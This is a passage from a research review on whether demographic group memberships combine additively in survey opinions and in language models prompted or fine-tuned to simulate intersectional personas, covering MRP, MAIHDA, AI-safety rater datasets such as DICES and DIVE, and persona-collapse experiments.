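| Memberships | Equally likely shifts, in points | Average squared shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10, −10 | 100 |
| 2 | +20, 0, 0, −20 | 200 |
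| 3 | +30, +10, +10, +10, −10, −10, −10, −30 | 300 |

Some memberships cancel each other out, but squaring gives more weight to cases where they reinforce each other. The average therefore grows in proportion to the number of memberships. The actual increase was slightly less than threefold overall. For individual combinations of three attributes, such as age, race and religion, it ranged from 2.1 to 4.6 times, with a median of 2.9.

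The 2.5-fold figure is for squared distance, so the ordinary distance from the population grew about 1.6-fold. By either measure, the result supports Simmel's view that additional memberships make people more individual, and suggests that plain addition can explain much of the effect.

### Borrowing strength from larger groups

Pollsters can estimate the opinions of small groups with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) credits Gelman and Little with proposing in 1997. First, a statistical model fitted to all the respondents at once estimates the opinions of people with each combination of characteristics, such as young Hispanic women in Ohio. Poststratification then weights each estimate by the number of such people in a census or larger survey to produce figures for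 states, age groups or the whole country.

The first step borrows strength from larger groups. A multilevel model predicts a small group's answer from its components and then moves the prediction toward the answers its members actually gave. In a simple version, the weight on the group's own answers is

n / (n + k)

where n is the number of respondents and k is the variance of answers within a group divided by the variance of interaction effects across groups. On a yes-or-no question with opinion near 50%, the variance within a group is 0.25. If interaction effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is 0.0025, so k is 100. Suppose that one group's real interaction effect is 12 points, and that its respondents happen to reflect this exactly.

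| Respondents in the group | Weight on their own answers | Interaction effect in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 2 points |
| 100 | 50% | 6 points |
| 400 | 80% | 9.6 points |

Pooling shrinks a group's estimated interaction effect more when the group is smaller. The estimates are therefore weak evidence that small groups are additive, because the method pulls them toward addition when data are scarce. They are easier to defend as predictions. With 20 respondents, the standard error of a group's raw percentage is about 11 points, so an apparent interaction of 12 points could easily be noise. Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average, but less accurate for small groups that really are unusual.

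Researchers also have to decide which interactions to include. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) warns that the combinations can outnumber the respondents and that including every interaction can make the estimates unstable. It describes earlier work that estimated state opinion from national polls, using 64 demographic categories in each of 50 states, or 3,200 combinations. The method worked well with separate effects for demographics and states, but it was unclear how it would perform with interactions between them.

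Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend judging simulated respondents against multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), because the effects of real people's group memberships on their opinions are nearly additive, as MRP usually assumes. Persona prompting would then have to beat an established method that already gives estimates for groups with one respondent or none.

### What MAIHDA studies find

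Health researchers measure how much intersections matter with a related method called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). *Understanding unequal ageing* explains that ordinary regression struggles to do this because a model with every two-, three- and four-way interaction is hard to interpret and has too few people in some groups.

A MAIHDA analysis has two main stages. The researcher first assigns each person to an intersectional group and calculates how much of the variation between individuals lies between groups. The researcher then adds the main effects, which are the separate effects of age, gender and the other characteristics that define the groups, and calculates how much of the variation between groups they explain. The variation between groups that remains unexplained is a measure of interaction. A large share of variation between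 groups at the first stage is not evidence of interaction, because main effects alone could produce it.

*Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers* reports that intersectional groups accounted for 23.2% of the individual differences in whether people had a primary care provider. Individually, age explained 48.4% of the variation between groups, immigration status 17.8%, income 5.9%, race 5.1% and gender 5.0%. These total 82.2%, so if the contributions do not overlap, interactions could account for the remaining 18% or so of the variation between groups, which is roughly 4% of all the differences between individuals.

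According to Rennard and Xypolopoulos, the MAIHDA literature finds that main effects account for most of the variation between groups. In *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, Humbert (2024) analyzed a survey of more than 42,000 people about gender-based violence in European research organizations. Dividing respondents into more intersectional groups did not significantly change the share of variation that lay between groups.

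The objection about small groups applies here too, because MAIHDA also pulls its estimates for individual groups toward what their components predict. The objection is weaker for the overall share of variation, which the model calculates from all the groups together while allowing for sampling noise. A study could therefore measure the general importance of interactions fairly well and still miss a large interaction in a particular group. Researchers also dispute what the models show about disadvantage. *Understanding unequal ageing* reports that Lizotte and colleagues challenged the usual interpretation and that Evans and colleagues rejected their concerns as unfounded.

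These studies mostly concern health, access to care and exposure to harm, and group memberships may combine differently for such outcomes than for opinions. The studies are useful here mainly because they show that main effects can also dominate outside Pew's questions.

### When raters judge the safety of AI

Studies of people who judge AI systems seem to show the opposite. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a set of chatbot conversations that a demographically varied group of raters had judged for safety. The users in these conversations had tried to provoke the chatbot into unsafe answers. In one, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the White raters.

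Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analyzed ratings of 1,340 such conversations by 252 people in the United States and India. Between 60 and 104 people rated each conversation. The researchers compared two models, one with separate effects for race, gender, age and education, and one that let race interact with the other characteristics. They reported strong interactions between race and gender. The table below is derived from their estimates for the whole dataset.

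| Raters | Women's odds of giving a less safe rating, relative to men's |
|---|---|
| White | 1.27 |
| East Asian | 0.59 |
| South Asian | 1.99 |

Without interactions, the ratio would be the same in every row. The East Asian ratio is 0.465 times the White one, with a 95% interval from 0.232 to 0.928. The South Asian ratio is 1.564 times the White one, but its interval, 0.873 to 2.826, includes 1, the value for no interaction. Homan and colleagues write that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate conversations as unsafe. This misreads the 0.465, which compares the gap between women and men among East Asian raters with the same gap among White raters.

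Even the East Asian result may be due to chance. The model has 35 terms for interactions of race with gender, age or education, and this is the only one whose interval excludes no effect. Of 35 intervals, we should expect one or two to do so by chance. A second model, limited to conversations that experts had graded for harm, gave nearly the same ratio, but it used some of the same ratings, so it is not an independent test.

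The samples also included few people, despite more than 100,000 ratings. Only 24 raters were East Asian and 10 were Indigenous. Homan and colleagues highlight Indigenous raters without a college education, who were more likely to see conversations as unsafe. The estimated ratio for this interaction is about 3.1, but its interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7.

Adding all the interactions to the model raised the share of variation that the measured characteristics explained only from 28.1% to 29.7%, and Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the models with and without interactions had roughly the same predictive power. Their results are therefore much closer to those of Rennard and Xypolopoulos than their emphasis on intersectional effects suggests. In both datasets, the characteristics' separate effects account for most of what they explain, though neither dataset rules out large interactions in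 a few small groups.

The clearest interactions in the DICES data are between race and the set of conversations, not between two group memberships. South Asian raters reacted much more strongly than White raters to the third set, which contained more unsafe material (ratio 3.3, interval 1.7 to 6.4). The third set's raters all lived in the United States, while earlier sets had raters in India, so the South Asian raters being compared may also have lived in different countries.

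Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited raters specifically to study intersections. Their dataset, DIVE, has ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. The main analysis used 637 people in the United States and Britain, spread almost evenly over 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. Differences between broad groups were modest. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher personal harm score than a White rater, and a woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher one than a man.

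They then measured each group's cohesion with an index from *GRASP* (2023), which divides agreement within the group by agreement between its members and everyone else. A value above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The index was 1.12 for Black raters and 1.04 for raters aged 18 to 27, but 1.39 for Black raters in that age range. It was 1.30 for Black raters aged 28 to 43. Of the 31 pairs, only these two remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. No combination of age and gender was significant even before the correction.

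Rastogi and colleagues conclude that intersectional groups have distinctive views, which seems right for young Black raters. But cohesion does not measure whether the combined effect of race and age differs from the sum of their separate effects. If being Black and being young each raised harm scores by a fixed amount on the same images, young Black raters would differ most from outsiders, and their index could rise without any interaction effect. The difference between 1.12 and 1.39 is suggestive, but the study does not estimate what additive effects alone would produce.

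Two studies from 2026 give reasons for caution about rater effects in general. *Who and What? (2026)* split the raters of D3CODE, a multinational dataset of judgments about offensive language, into two halves and modeled each separately. The importance that raters attached to care, measured by a questionnaire on moral intuitions, was the only characteristic that had an effect by itself in both halves. The study also reports four intersectional effects: age and socioeconomic status among Egyptian raters, and socioeconomic status and belief in equality among Chinese raters. The last combines a nationality with a value, so only the other three are interactions between social affiliations.

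*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) compared several datasets of safety ratings. Including raters' demographic characteristics improved the statistical fit in all but two datasets, but reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only 5.25% on average. Interactions between these characteristics could explain some of the remaining variation, as could ordinary disagreement among members of the same group.

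### What closed questions cannot show

Closed questions record which answer people choose but not why, so people with different reasons can produce identical figures, as in the example of the hotel guests. DIVE is more informative because raters could indicate the type of harm and explain their answers, and they left 5,372 comments. Pew's fixed answers can't be used in this way to check whether groups that appear additive also reason similarly.

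They also do not show how much a subject matters to someone. Suppose 60% of both young and old members of a church favor a change in immigration law, but only the young members would change their vote over it. Answers to a question about support would be the same for both groups. Interaction effects could be common in what people care about even if they are rare in the opinions people give when a pollster raises a subject, and the Pew analysis would not detect them.

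Bowleg's warning about questionnaires also applies to these results, because a national survey has little room for questions about situations that mainly people with a particular combination of identities encounter. Rennard and Xypolopoulos say that their test neither captures nor contradicts accounts of intersectionality based on experience and social structure.

The Pew results come from English-language surveys conducted in the United States between 2017 and 2021. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found the same pattern when they divided the waves into two halves, but 84% of the respondents in the smaller half also appeared in the other, so the check used new questions but mostly the same people. Race and party in the United States may not combine in the same way as caste and religion in India or ethnicity and language in Malaysia. The rater studies include people in other countries, but they concern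 offensive or unsafe content and have too few people in most intersections to show how group memberships combine there.

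## Experiments that prompt models with several identities

In surveys, the opinion shifts associated with two groups roughly add up among people who belong to both. Rennard and Xypolopoulos did not find this pattern in language models in the largest test of persona prompting, which gave eight models two or three identities at once. The models usually answered as if one of those identities had little or no influence, which the researchers call collapse.

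The eight models ranged from open models with 7–9 billion parameters to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both released in 2026. Rennard and Xypolopoulos prompted each model to act as an expert demographic researcher, imagine 1,000 people matching a profile, and divide them among the possible answers to one Pew question. Each profile named one, two or three identities, and they used a separate prompt for average Americans. They collected 15.7 million simulated distributions and compared them with the real groups' answers.

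### Errors as tracers

A model tends to get each group wrong in a characteristic way, so its errors for Black Republicans are better evidence of which identity influenced its answer than the answer alone. On the question about paying bills, for example, GPT-4o-mini moved high earners' answers in the right direction, but by a total variation distance of 0.55 instead of 0.22. On a question about job worries, real Hispanic respondents differ from the population by 0.23, but the model gave them the same answers as average Americans.

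Among real people, the opinion shifts associated with each group nearly add. If a model also adds them, its error when simulating people who belong to both groups should be roughly the sum of its errors for each group. If it uses only one identity, it should repeat its error for that group. The table gives an invented example in percentage points.

| | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
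| Error for Black people | +8 | −8 | 0 |
| Error for Republicans | 0 | −6 | +6 |
| Sum of the two errors | +8 | −14 | +6 |
| Actual error for Black Republicans | +8 | −9 | +1 |

Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared errors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two errors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example, the actual error for Black Republicans has a similarity of 0.99 with the error for Black people and 0.94 with the sum, so the single-identity error is the closer match. They repeated this comparison for every pair of identities on every question, always comparing the sum with whichever of the two single-identity errors was closer to the actual error. The single-identity error was closer than the sum in 75.3% to 81.2% of comparisons, depending on the model.

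### Calibrating the contest

These win rates are hard to interpret without a reference point. As in the survey comparison, the single errors have two chances to beat the sum, and many close comparisons come down to noise. The median gap between the two similarities was only 0.023. The sum would therefore lose many comparisons even if a model added perfectly, and win some even if the model collapsed completely.

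Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this comparison on artificial cases where they knew the right answer. They first ran one survey wave four times to measure how much a model's answers vary between runs. They then built cases by adding together GPT-4o-mini's real errors for two groups, plus some of this random variation. The single error still fit best 40.3% of the time. In a second set of cases, they used only the larger of the two errors plus random variation, and the single error fit best 84.3% of the time.

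GPT-4o-mini's actual rate was 78.4%. The collapse index shows where this lies between the two reference points:

(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 38.1 / 44.0 = 0.87

An index of 0 means addition and 1 means complete collapse. The table bases the reference points on each model's own random variation, which gives GPT-4o-mini an index of 0.86.

| Model | Single error wins, two identities | Collapse index | Full sum wins, three identities |
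|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.1% | 0.90 | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.8% | 0.83 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 0.86 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9% | 0.85 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 0.86 | 7.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 0.90 | 8.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.3% | 0.84 | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 0.95 | 10.0% |

An index of 0.87 could mean that the model collapses completely in most cases and adds in the rest, or that it gives one identity much more weight than the other in nearly every case. Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge that their contest cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The index therefore does not show that the model ignores an identity 87% of the time.

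With three identities, the candidates for the best match are the sum of all three errors, the three single errors, and the errors for the three possible pairs. The sum matched best in only 7.8% to 10.0% of cases. It would have matched best in 67.2% of cases if GPT-4o-mini added perfectly and in 6.6% if it collapsed completely, so the models are close to complete collapse here. The error for a pair matched best in 52% to 66% of cases, and a single error in roughly a third. A third identity therefore had almost no detectable influence.

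All of a model's answers share some error, because the model gets even the average American wrong. The error for a randomly chosen, unrelated identity therefore had a median similarity of 0.84 with the error for a pair, only slightly below the sum's 0.94 and the better single error's 0.96. Adding two errors also counts the shared part twice. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos subtracted it once, GPT-4o-mini's single errors won 73.6% of contests, the reference points moved to 35.5% and 83.1%, and its index fell to 0.80. The corrected index ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the eight models, so the finding still holds.

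The shared error weakens another of their comparisons. They fitted weights to the two identities, as they had for real people, and found a median total of 0.98 for the models and 1.83 for people. But the models' weights apply to errors rather than to opinion shifts, as the people's do. Even a perfectly additive model would have weights totaling close to 1 if most of its error were shared. GPT-4o-mini's total was still about 1 where the two errors had little in common, which is better evidence of collapse.

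The fairest comparison uses opinion shifts for both the surveys and GPT-4o-mini. In the surveys, the sum of two groups' shifts performed best in 44.4% of cases, close to the 49.3% expected if the shifts added perfectly. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum performed best in only 9.3% of the same cases, compared with an expected 29.7%.

### Which identities the models drop

A model that kept only the identity with more influence on real opinion would lose less information than one that chose at random. The eight models kept that identity in 53.3% to 57.9% of cases, only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance.

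The models also consistently used some kinds of identity more than others. The five models that Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested most fully used race 9.5 percentage points less often than its influence on real people would justify, religion 5.0 points less often, and gender 12.5 points more often. They underused race even on a survey wave about racial issues. In GPT-4o-mini, the deficit came from minority identities. The model underused Black, Hispanic, Asian, mixed-race, atheist and Jewish identities by 19 to 23 points, but overused White identity by 16.

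The deficits for race and religion were already present in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before developers trained it to follow instructions. Race was 10.8 points below its proper level in the base model, and later training changed this by only 0.6 points (95% confidence interval −3.5 to +4.7). Religion was 5.3 points below its proper level and also barely changed. Mistral-7B gave similar results. For these two models, the text used in the first stage of training is a more likely source of the deficits than alignment training that discourages generalizing about race and religion. Nobody outside the companies can run the same test on GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

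### Wrong estimates for single groups

Collapse is not the main reason simulated respondents are inaccurate. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared three ways of estimating the answers of people with two identities.

| Method | Average distance from the real answers |
|---|---|
| Ask GPT-4o-mini about both identities together | 0.238 |
| Add GPT-4o-mini's separate estimates for the two groups | 0.247 |
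| Add the two groups' real survey results | 0.062 |

Forcing the model's estimates to be additive made them slightly worse, because the estimates for single groups were wrong. Adding correct figures for the single groups removed about three-quarters of the error. Some of the model's error may also reflect real changes in opinion, since the surveys date from 2017 to 2021 and the prompts did not mention a year.

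Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that collapse currently hardly reduces accuracy. Collapse would matter more if models' estimates for single groups improved. On the same questions, GPT-5.5's error was 34% to 38% lower than GPT-4o-mini's, but it collapsed just as often. For now, a pollster who has survey results for Black people and for Republicans should add those results, and has little reason to ask a model about Black Republicans.

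The study's evidence about its newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, is limited. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested them on only two of the 15 survey waves, one about local crime and personal worries and one about science. Their three-identity profiles used only age, gender, race and income.

A later test, *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict the collapse finding. The researchers had 13 open models answer questionnaire items about 10,000 invented Indian people, each with six identities, including caste and religion. They fitted a regression that gave each identity its own effect, then checked whether the combined effects of 738 pairs of identities differed from the sum of their separate effects. On average, only 3.0% of the pairs did.

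The two results can both be true, because this regression never compares an identity's effect in a long prompt with its effect when it appears alone. For example, a model might raise a person's anxiety score by 4 points if the prompt says only "Muslim" and by 3 points if it says only "woman", but ignore gender whenever the prompt also mentions religion. The regression would show an effect of 4 points for being Muslim, none for being a woman, and no interaction. Rennard and Xypolopoulos would call the same behavior collapse. Rahul and colleagues also studied the traits that models attribute to individuals, without comparing them to real people's answers.

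### Changing the wording

Rewording the prompt did not prevent collapse. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tried having the model play one person at a time and reading the probabilities it assigned to each answer without generating text. The model still collapsed onto one identity in 75.3% to 83.4% of comparisons across five model families. Telling GPT-4o-mini to integrate both identities changed its collapse rate from 79.4% to 79.5%, and telling it to reason step by step produced 79.0%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same instructions raised the rate from 79.7% to 83.1% and 85.5%, respectively. Reversing the order of the identities left the surviving identity unchanged in 76% of cases for Gemma-2-9B and 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so position in the prompt explains little about which identity survives.

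The wording of a prompt affects how models portray a group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine kinds of prompt on five open models, using 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender. The prompts differed in how they assigned the role, for example by telling the model "You are a Hispanic woman" or by giving it an interview in which the person states their gender and ethnicity. They also differed in how they conveyed identity, such as through a description or a name like "Ms. Garcia".

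Using names and an interview format in prompts reduced stereotyped language in the models' self-descriptions. For example, models were less likely to fill Black people's self-descriptions with words like "resilience" and "strength". The interview format also helped in a test on 100 Pew questions. When the prompt described the person's identity explicitly, the format reduced the average distance from real opinions for the best-performing model, OLMo-2-7B, from about 0.14 to 0.12. Names alone brought no similar improvement on these questions, and they can mislead models, which sometimes took a surname associated with Black Americans to mean that the person lived in France.

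Larger models were not better at matching real opinions, and Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse than random answers. Llama often identified the majority opinion correctly, but in 88% of cases it gave a single answer a probability above 0.999, whereas real groups are rarely close to unanimous.

These experiments compare simulated Hispanic women with real Hispanic women, but not with a prediction based on the separate effects of being Hispanic and being a woman. Better prompt wording may therefore make simulations of an intersectional group more accurate without improving how the model combines identities.

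### How many attributes to include

In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested every combination of the attributes available in five datasets. People in these datasets had rated texts for toxicity, sentiment, politeness or offensiveness, or had described emotional events. Five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters had to predict a person's label from the text and some of that person's attributes.

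The researchers measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa on every task except emotion. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and the weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. Attributes helped most often on the toxicity task, whose dataset had eight attributes and so 255 possible combinations.

| Model | No attributes | Best combination | All eight | Attributes in the best combination |
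|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.230 | 0.271 | 0.231 | Importance of religion |
| Llama | 0.275 | 0.299 | 0.258 | LGBTQ status, race |
| Qwen | 0.157 | 0.294 | 0.240 | Age, LGBTQ status, importance of religion |
| Mistral | 0.276 | 0.323 | 0.271 | LGBTQ status, political affiliation |
| DeepSeek | 0.100 | none better than no attributes | 0.072 | none |

Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks at one to three attributes and then declines relative to the best small combination. Compared with a prompt with no attributes, using all eight changed agreement little for Gemma, Llama and Mistral, raised it considerably for Qwen and lowered it for DeepSeek.

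The comparison also overstates the advantage of the best combination. If all 255 combinations were equally good and their scores varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best would beat the average by nearly 0.03. The real scores are not independent, because the models rated the same texts, so the overstatement may be smaller. The full set of attributes is at a disadvantage because it is only one combination. But chance alone would tend to put the peak at four attributes, which have 70 combinations, compared with eight for single attributes. A peak at one to three attributes is therefore some evidence that short prompts work better on this task.

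The pattern is weaker on other tasks. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no attributes, and mentioning race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252. On emotion, mentioning age raised Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points, but every demographic prompt made Gemma and DeepSeek perform worse. The limit of three attributes also had exceptions, as DeepSeek did best on sentiment with five and Llama did best on emotion with combinations of four or five.

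Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that an attribute's influence on people's ratings did not predict whether prompting with it would help: none of 25 correlations was statistically significant. They propose that coherence matters, meaning how similarly the groups within an attribute react to the same words. Race and LGBTQ status were fairly coherent on toxicity (0.250 and 0.208 on a scale from −1 to 1) and appeared in several of the best combinations for that task. Gender was strongly incoherent on sentiment (−0.633) and mostly did not help there.

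This explanation has problems. A prompt normally names one gender at a time, so disagreement between men and women should not impair a model that can predict how each group reacts. The results on offensiveness also contradict it. Race was the only attribute that improved any model's agreement there, although its coherence was 0.058. Age was more coherent, at 0.139, but caused some of the largest declines.

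Other researchers have found that longer descriptions help. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) describe one study in which additional attributes made simulated survey respondents more realistic, and another in which irrelevant details such as favorite colors lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points. They suggest that extra attributes may help on questions that divide people, where the answer depends on who is responding, but may only move the model away from the majority's answer on questions where most people agree.

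### Evidence from inside the models

Collapse could occur because a model has never learned how intersectional groups differ, or because it has learned this but does not use it. To find out which, Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied 169 groups defined by two attributes, such as young Democrats. Robbani measured how far apart the groups' real answers to Pew questions were, and how far apart Mistral-7B's internal representations of the same groups were at more than a thousand locations in the network.

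The two sets of distances matched fairly well for combinations of age and party, with a correlation of about 0.6 even after a correction for having picked the best location. The correlation was lowest for combinations of race and religion, at 0.21 to 0.32. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also found that models drop these two attributes too often.

The model made little use of this information. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt brought its answers closer to the new group's real answers by only about 0.004 on average, compared with a total error of about 0.37. An instruction-trained version of Mistral was nearly as unresponsive. This measure counts only movement toward the group's real answers, so the models' answers could have changed more in other directions.

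Robbani's results suggest that weak knowledge and weak use both contribute, with weak knowledge mattering most for race and religion. However, Robbani altered internal activity only in Mistral-7B, so those experiments cannot establish why newer models collapse. Estimates that Robbani read directly from the model's internal representations were 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers, but averaging other groups' real answers to the same question was even more accurate.

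Kamruzzaman and colleagues used a simpler measure of internal activity. For each text, they identified the most active neurons in every layer and calculated what share of them were in this set only when the prompt mentioned a demographic attribute. On toxicity, attributes that brought more new neurons into the set in Qwen and Llama also produced better agreement with people, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.74. On sentiment, the relationship was reversed in Gemma and Mistral, with correlations of −0.89 and −0.73. DeepSeek had the most new activity, but no attribute improved its toxicity ratings. A large change in which neurons are most active is therefore poor evidence that the model understands the group.

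### Exaggerated differences and flattened groups

A model can exaggerate the differences between groups while making the members of each group too similar. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares models' simulated answers with real ones from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% among real people and up to 67% in a model.

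Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that GPT-4o-mini exaggerated the effect of some identities on opinion more than others. It nearly doubled the average opinion shift for party (from 0.071 to 0.130) and gender (from 0.039 to 0.074), barely increased the shift for religion, and left the shift for race unchanged at 0.080. When a prompt combined party and race, the model's answers were closer to those for party alone than to those for race alone in 73% of cases. Simulated Black Republicans are therefore likely to seem too much like other Republicans.

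In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied similarity within groups by comparing four models from 2023 with 3,200 human participants covering 16 identities, including Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They asked open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society, and collected 100 responses for each identity from each model.

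The models' responses were less diverse than people's on almost every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions in 100 attempts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text, so views held by a minority of a group rarely appear in its output. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's responses did not solve this, because the text became nonsensical before it became as varied as people's.

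They also found that responses for some simulated groups sounded like outsiders imitating the group. Online text that mentions a blind person, for example, is often written by someone who can see. When GPT-4 gave a visually impaired person's opinion on immigration, it focused on being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Prompting with a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "Black man" often brought responses closer to what Black participants wrote, although the improvement was smaller for white identities.

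Rennard and Xypolopoulos report that their simulated groups had more varied opinions than real ones, the opposite of flattening within groups. About half of the extra variety disappeared when they removed refusals to answer. Some of the rest probably comes from how they prompted the model. They asked for 1,000 people's answers in one reply, which lets a model give every option some support. Wang and colleagues collected responses separately, so a model can give the most typical answer each time, which makes the group look less varied.

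### Incongruous personas

Earlier research suggested that models have particular difficulty with unusual combinations of traits. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) defined an incongruous persona as one with a trait that makes another of its traits less likely, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending. Such people are common, since 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side.

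The researchers asked seven models to write statements from the point of view of a person with an assigned demographic identity and stance, and had GPT-4 judge whether each statement supported that stance. The table shows the average success rates.

| Subject | Congruous personas | Incongruous personas |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

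The average gap was 9.7 percentage points. In some failures, the model expressed the view stereotypical of the demographic group, although the prompt stated the opposite.

After correction for chance error in the Pew survey, Rennard and Xypolopoulos's simulations were no less accurate for rare combinations, such as Republican atheists, than for common ones. Before the correction, they were least accurate for rare combinations, with an average error of 0.277. But Pew had surveyed few such people, so the real figures were themselves unreliable. Chance error in the survey accounted for 0.099 of the 0.277, and the remaining 0.178 was below the average for typical groups. Among groups of at least 100 people, rare combinations were no harder to simulate even without the correction.

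They warn that any study that ignores group size will find a false penalty for unusual people, and suggest that this may have affected earlier work, including that of Liu, Diab and Fried. However, sampling noise is a poor explanation for the 9.7-point gap, because GPT-4 compared each statement with the stance in the prompt, not with the answers of a small survey group. The two studies also used different combinations. The model has to infer a Republican atheist's opinion on the question from two affiliations, whereas it only has to express the opinion already stated for the liberal who supports military spending.

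## Experiments that train models on group values

Prompted models tend to answer as if only one of a person's identities mattered. Training might correct this, because a model fine-tuned on answers from many groups could learn how belonging to each group affects people's answers and apply that to combinations of groups it wasn't trained on. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this worked for models trained on survey answers from Singapore. Those models' scores rose, but a model that ignored the personas could probably have scored higher.

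### Training on Singapore's survey answers

Tan and colleagues used the Singapore part of the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values. The Singapore part covers 2,012 people and 214 usable questions. The researchers grouped respondents by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, using one or two of these traits at a time, and kept the 98 groups with at least 30 members.

The training set contained 50 of these groups, defined either by one trait, such as Buddhists, or by sex and one other trait, such as Malay women. The other 48 groups were used for testing, and they combined age with religion, age with ethnicity, or ethnicity with religion. The training data therefore included "Buddhist" and "aged 55 to 64", but never together. Each model was prompted to answer as a typical Singaporean with the stated traits, and the correct response was the group's most common answer.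 The table shows how often each model answered correctly for the 48 new groups.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor2-8B | 35.6% | 72.0% |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B | 44.0% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2% | 66.1% |
| SEA-LION-v3-8B | 53.0% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 50.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 42.7% | 45.6% |
| Average | 45.0% | 62.4% |

Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on average. Five of the small open models overtook OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1, which scored 57.4% without this training.

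Some of the improvement came from models learning to give usable answers. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B refused to say how justifiable homosexuality was for any of the 98 groups, and Sailor2-8B never gave a valid answer about how often anyone used a mobile phone. After training, both models answered every question. Refusals had made up 4.9% of Llama-3.2-3B's test answers, which could account for a good part of its 6.6-point gain, but they explain very little of Sailor2-8B's gain.

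The training had less effect on free-form answers. A judge model compared these answers with GPT-4.1's, and the trained models' win rate on values rose by only 2.2 points on average. This win rate also doesn't measure whether either answer was right. In one published example, the most common view among Buddhist women was that the government definitely should not have the right to collect information about people without their knowledge. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B both answered that it probably should, and the judge rated them a tie.

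### Composition or the commonest answer

Tan and colleagues conclude that the models are "learning to synthesise a persona from its constituent demographic parts". But the test used the same 214 questions as the training. A model could improve by learning which answer Singaporeans usually give to each question, without using the persona. On 49 questions, such as whether the respondent had been a victim of crime in the past year, the most common answer was the same in every group.

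The natural check is to score a rule that ignores the persona and always gives the most common answer among the training groups. Neither the paper nor its appendices include this baseline, but Tan and colleagues do report how much the most common answer varied from group to group. Their score is the entropy of the groups' most common answers divided by its maximum, so it is 0 when all groups share one answer and 1 when they are spread evenly over the options. The average over all questions was 0.187. On a question with four options, that score could mean that 93% of groups share one answer and 7% share another. With ten options, the split could be 85% to 15%.

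These figures are only a guide, since disagreement is concentrated in some questions and the test groups may disagree more than the training groups. But even on divisive questions, a rule that ignores the persona scores fairly well. Tan and colleagues list the answers of 12 groups, defined by age and sex, to three of the most divisive questions, which cover taxing the rich, attending religious services and fear of war. Always giving the most common answer would be right for 6, 5 and 8 of the 12 groups respectively, or 53% overall.

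Across all 214 questions, the persona-blind rule would probably be right about 80% of the time or more. The best trained model managed 72.0%. If this estimate is roughly correct, the models had not finished learning the usual answer to each question, and their scores are no evidence that they had learned to combine identities. (They are no evidence against it either, as a model could do both things imperfectly.)

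The models' results on familiar groups are just as ambiguous. After training, the models averaged 63.9% on the 50 groups they had seen and 62.4% on the 48 they had not. They would show a small drop like this if they had learned to compose personas, but also if the personas had little effect on their answers.

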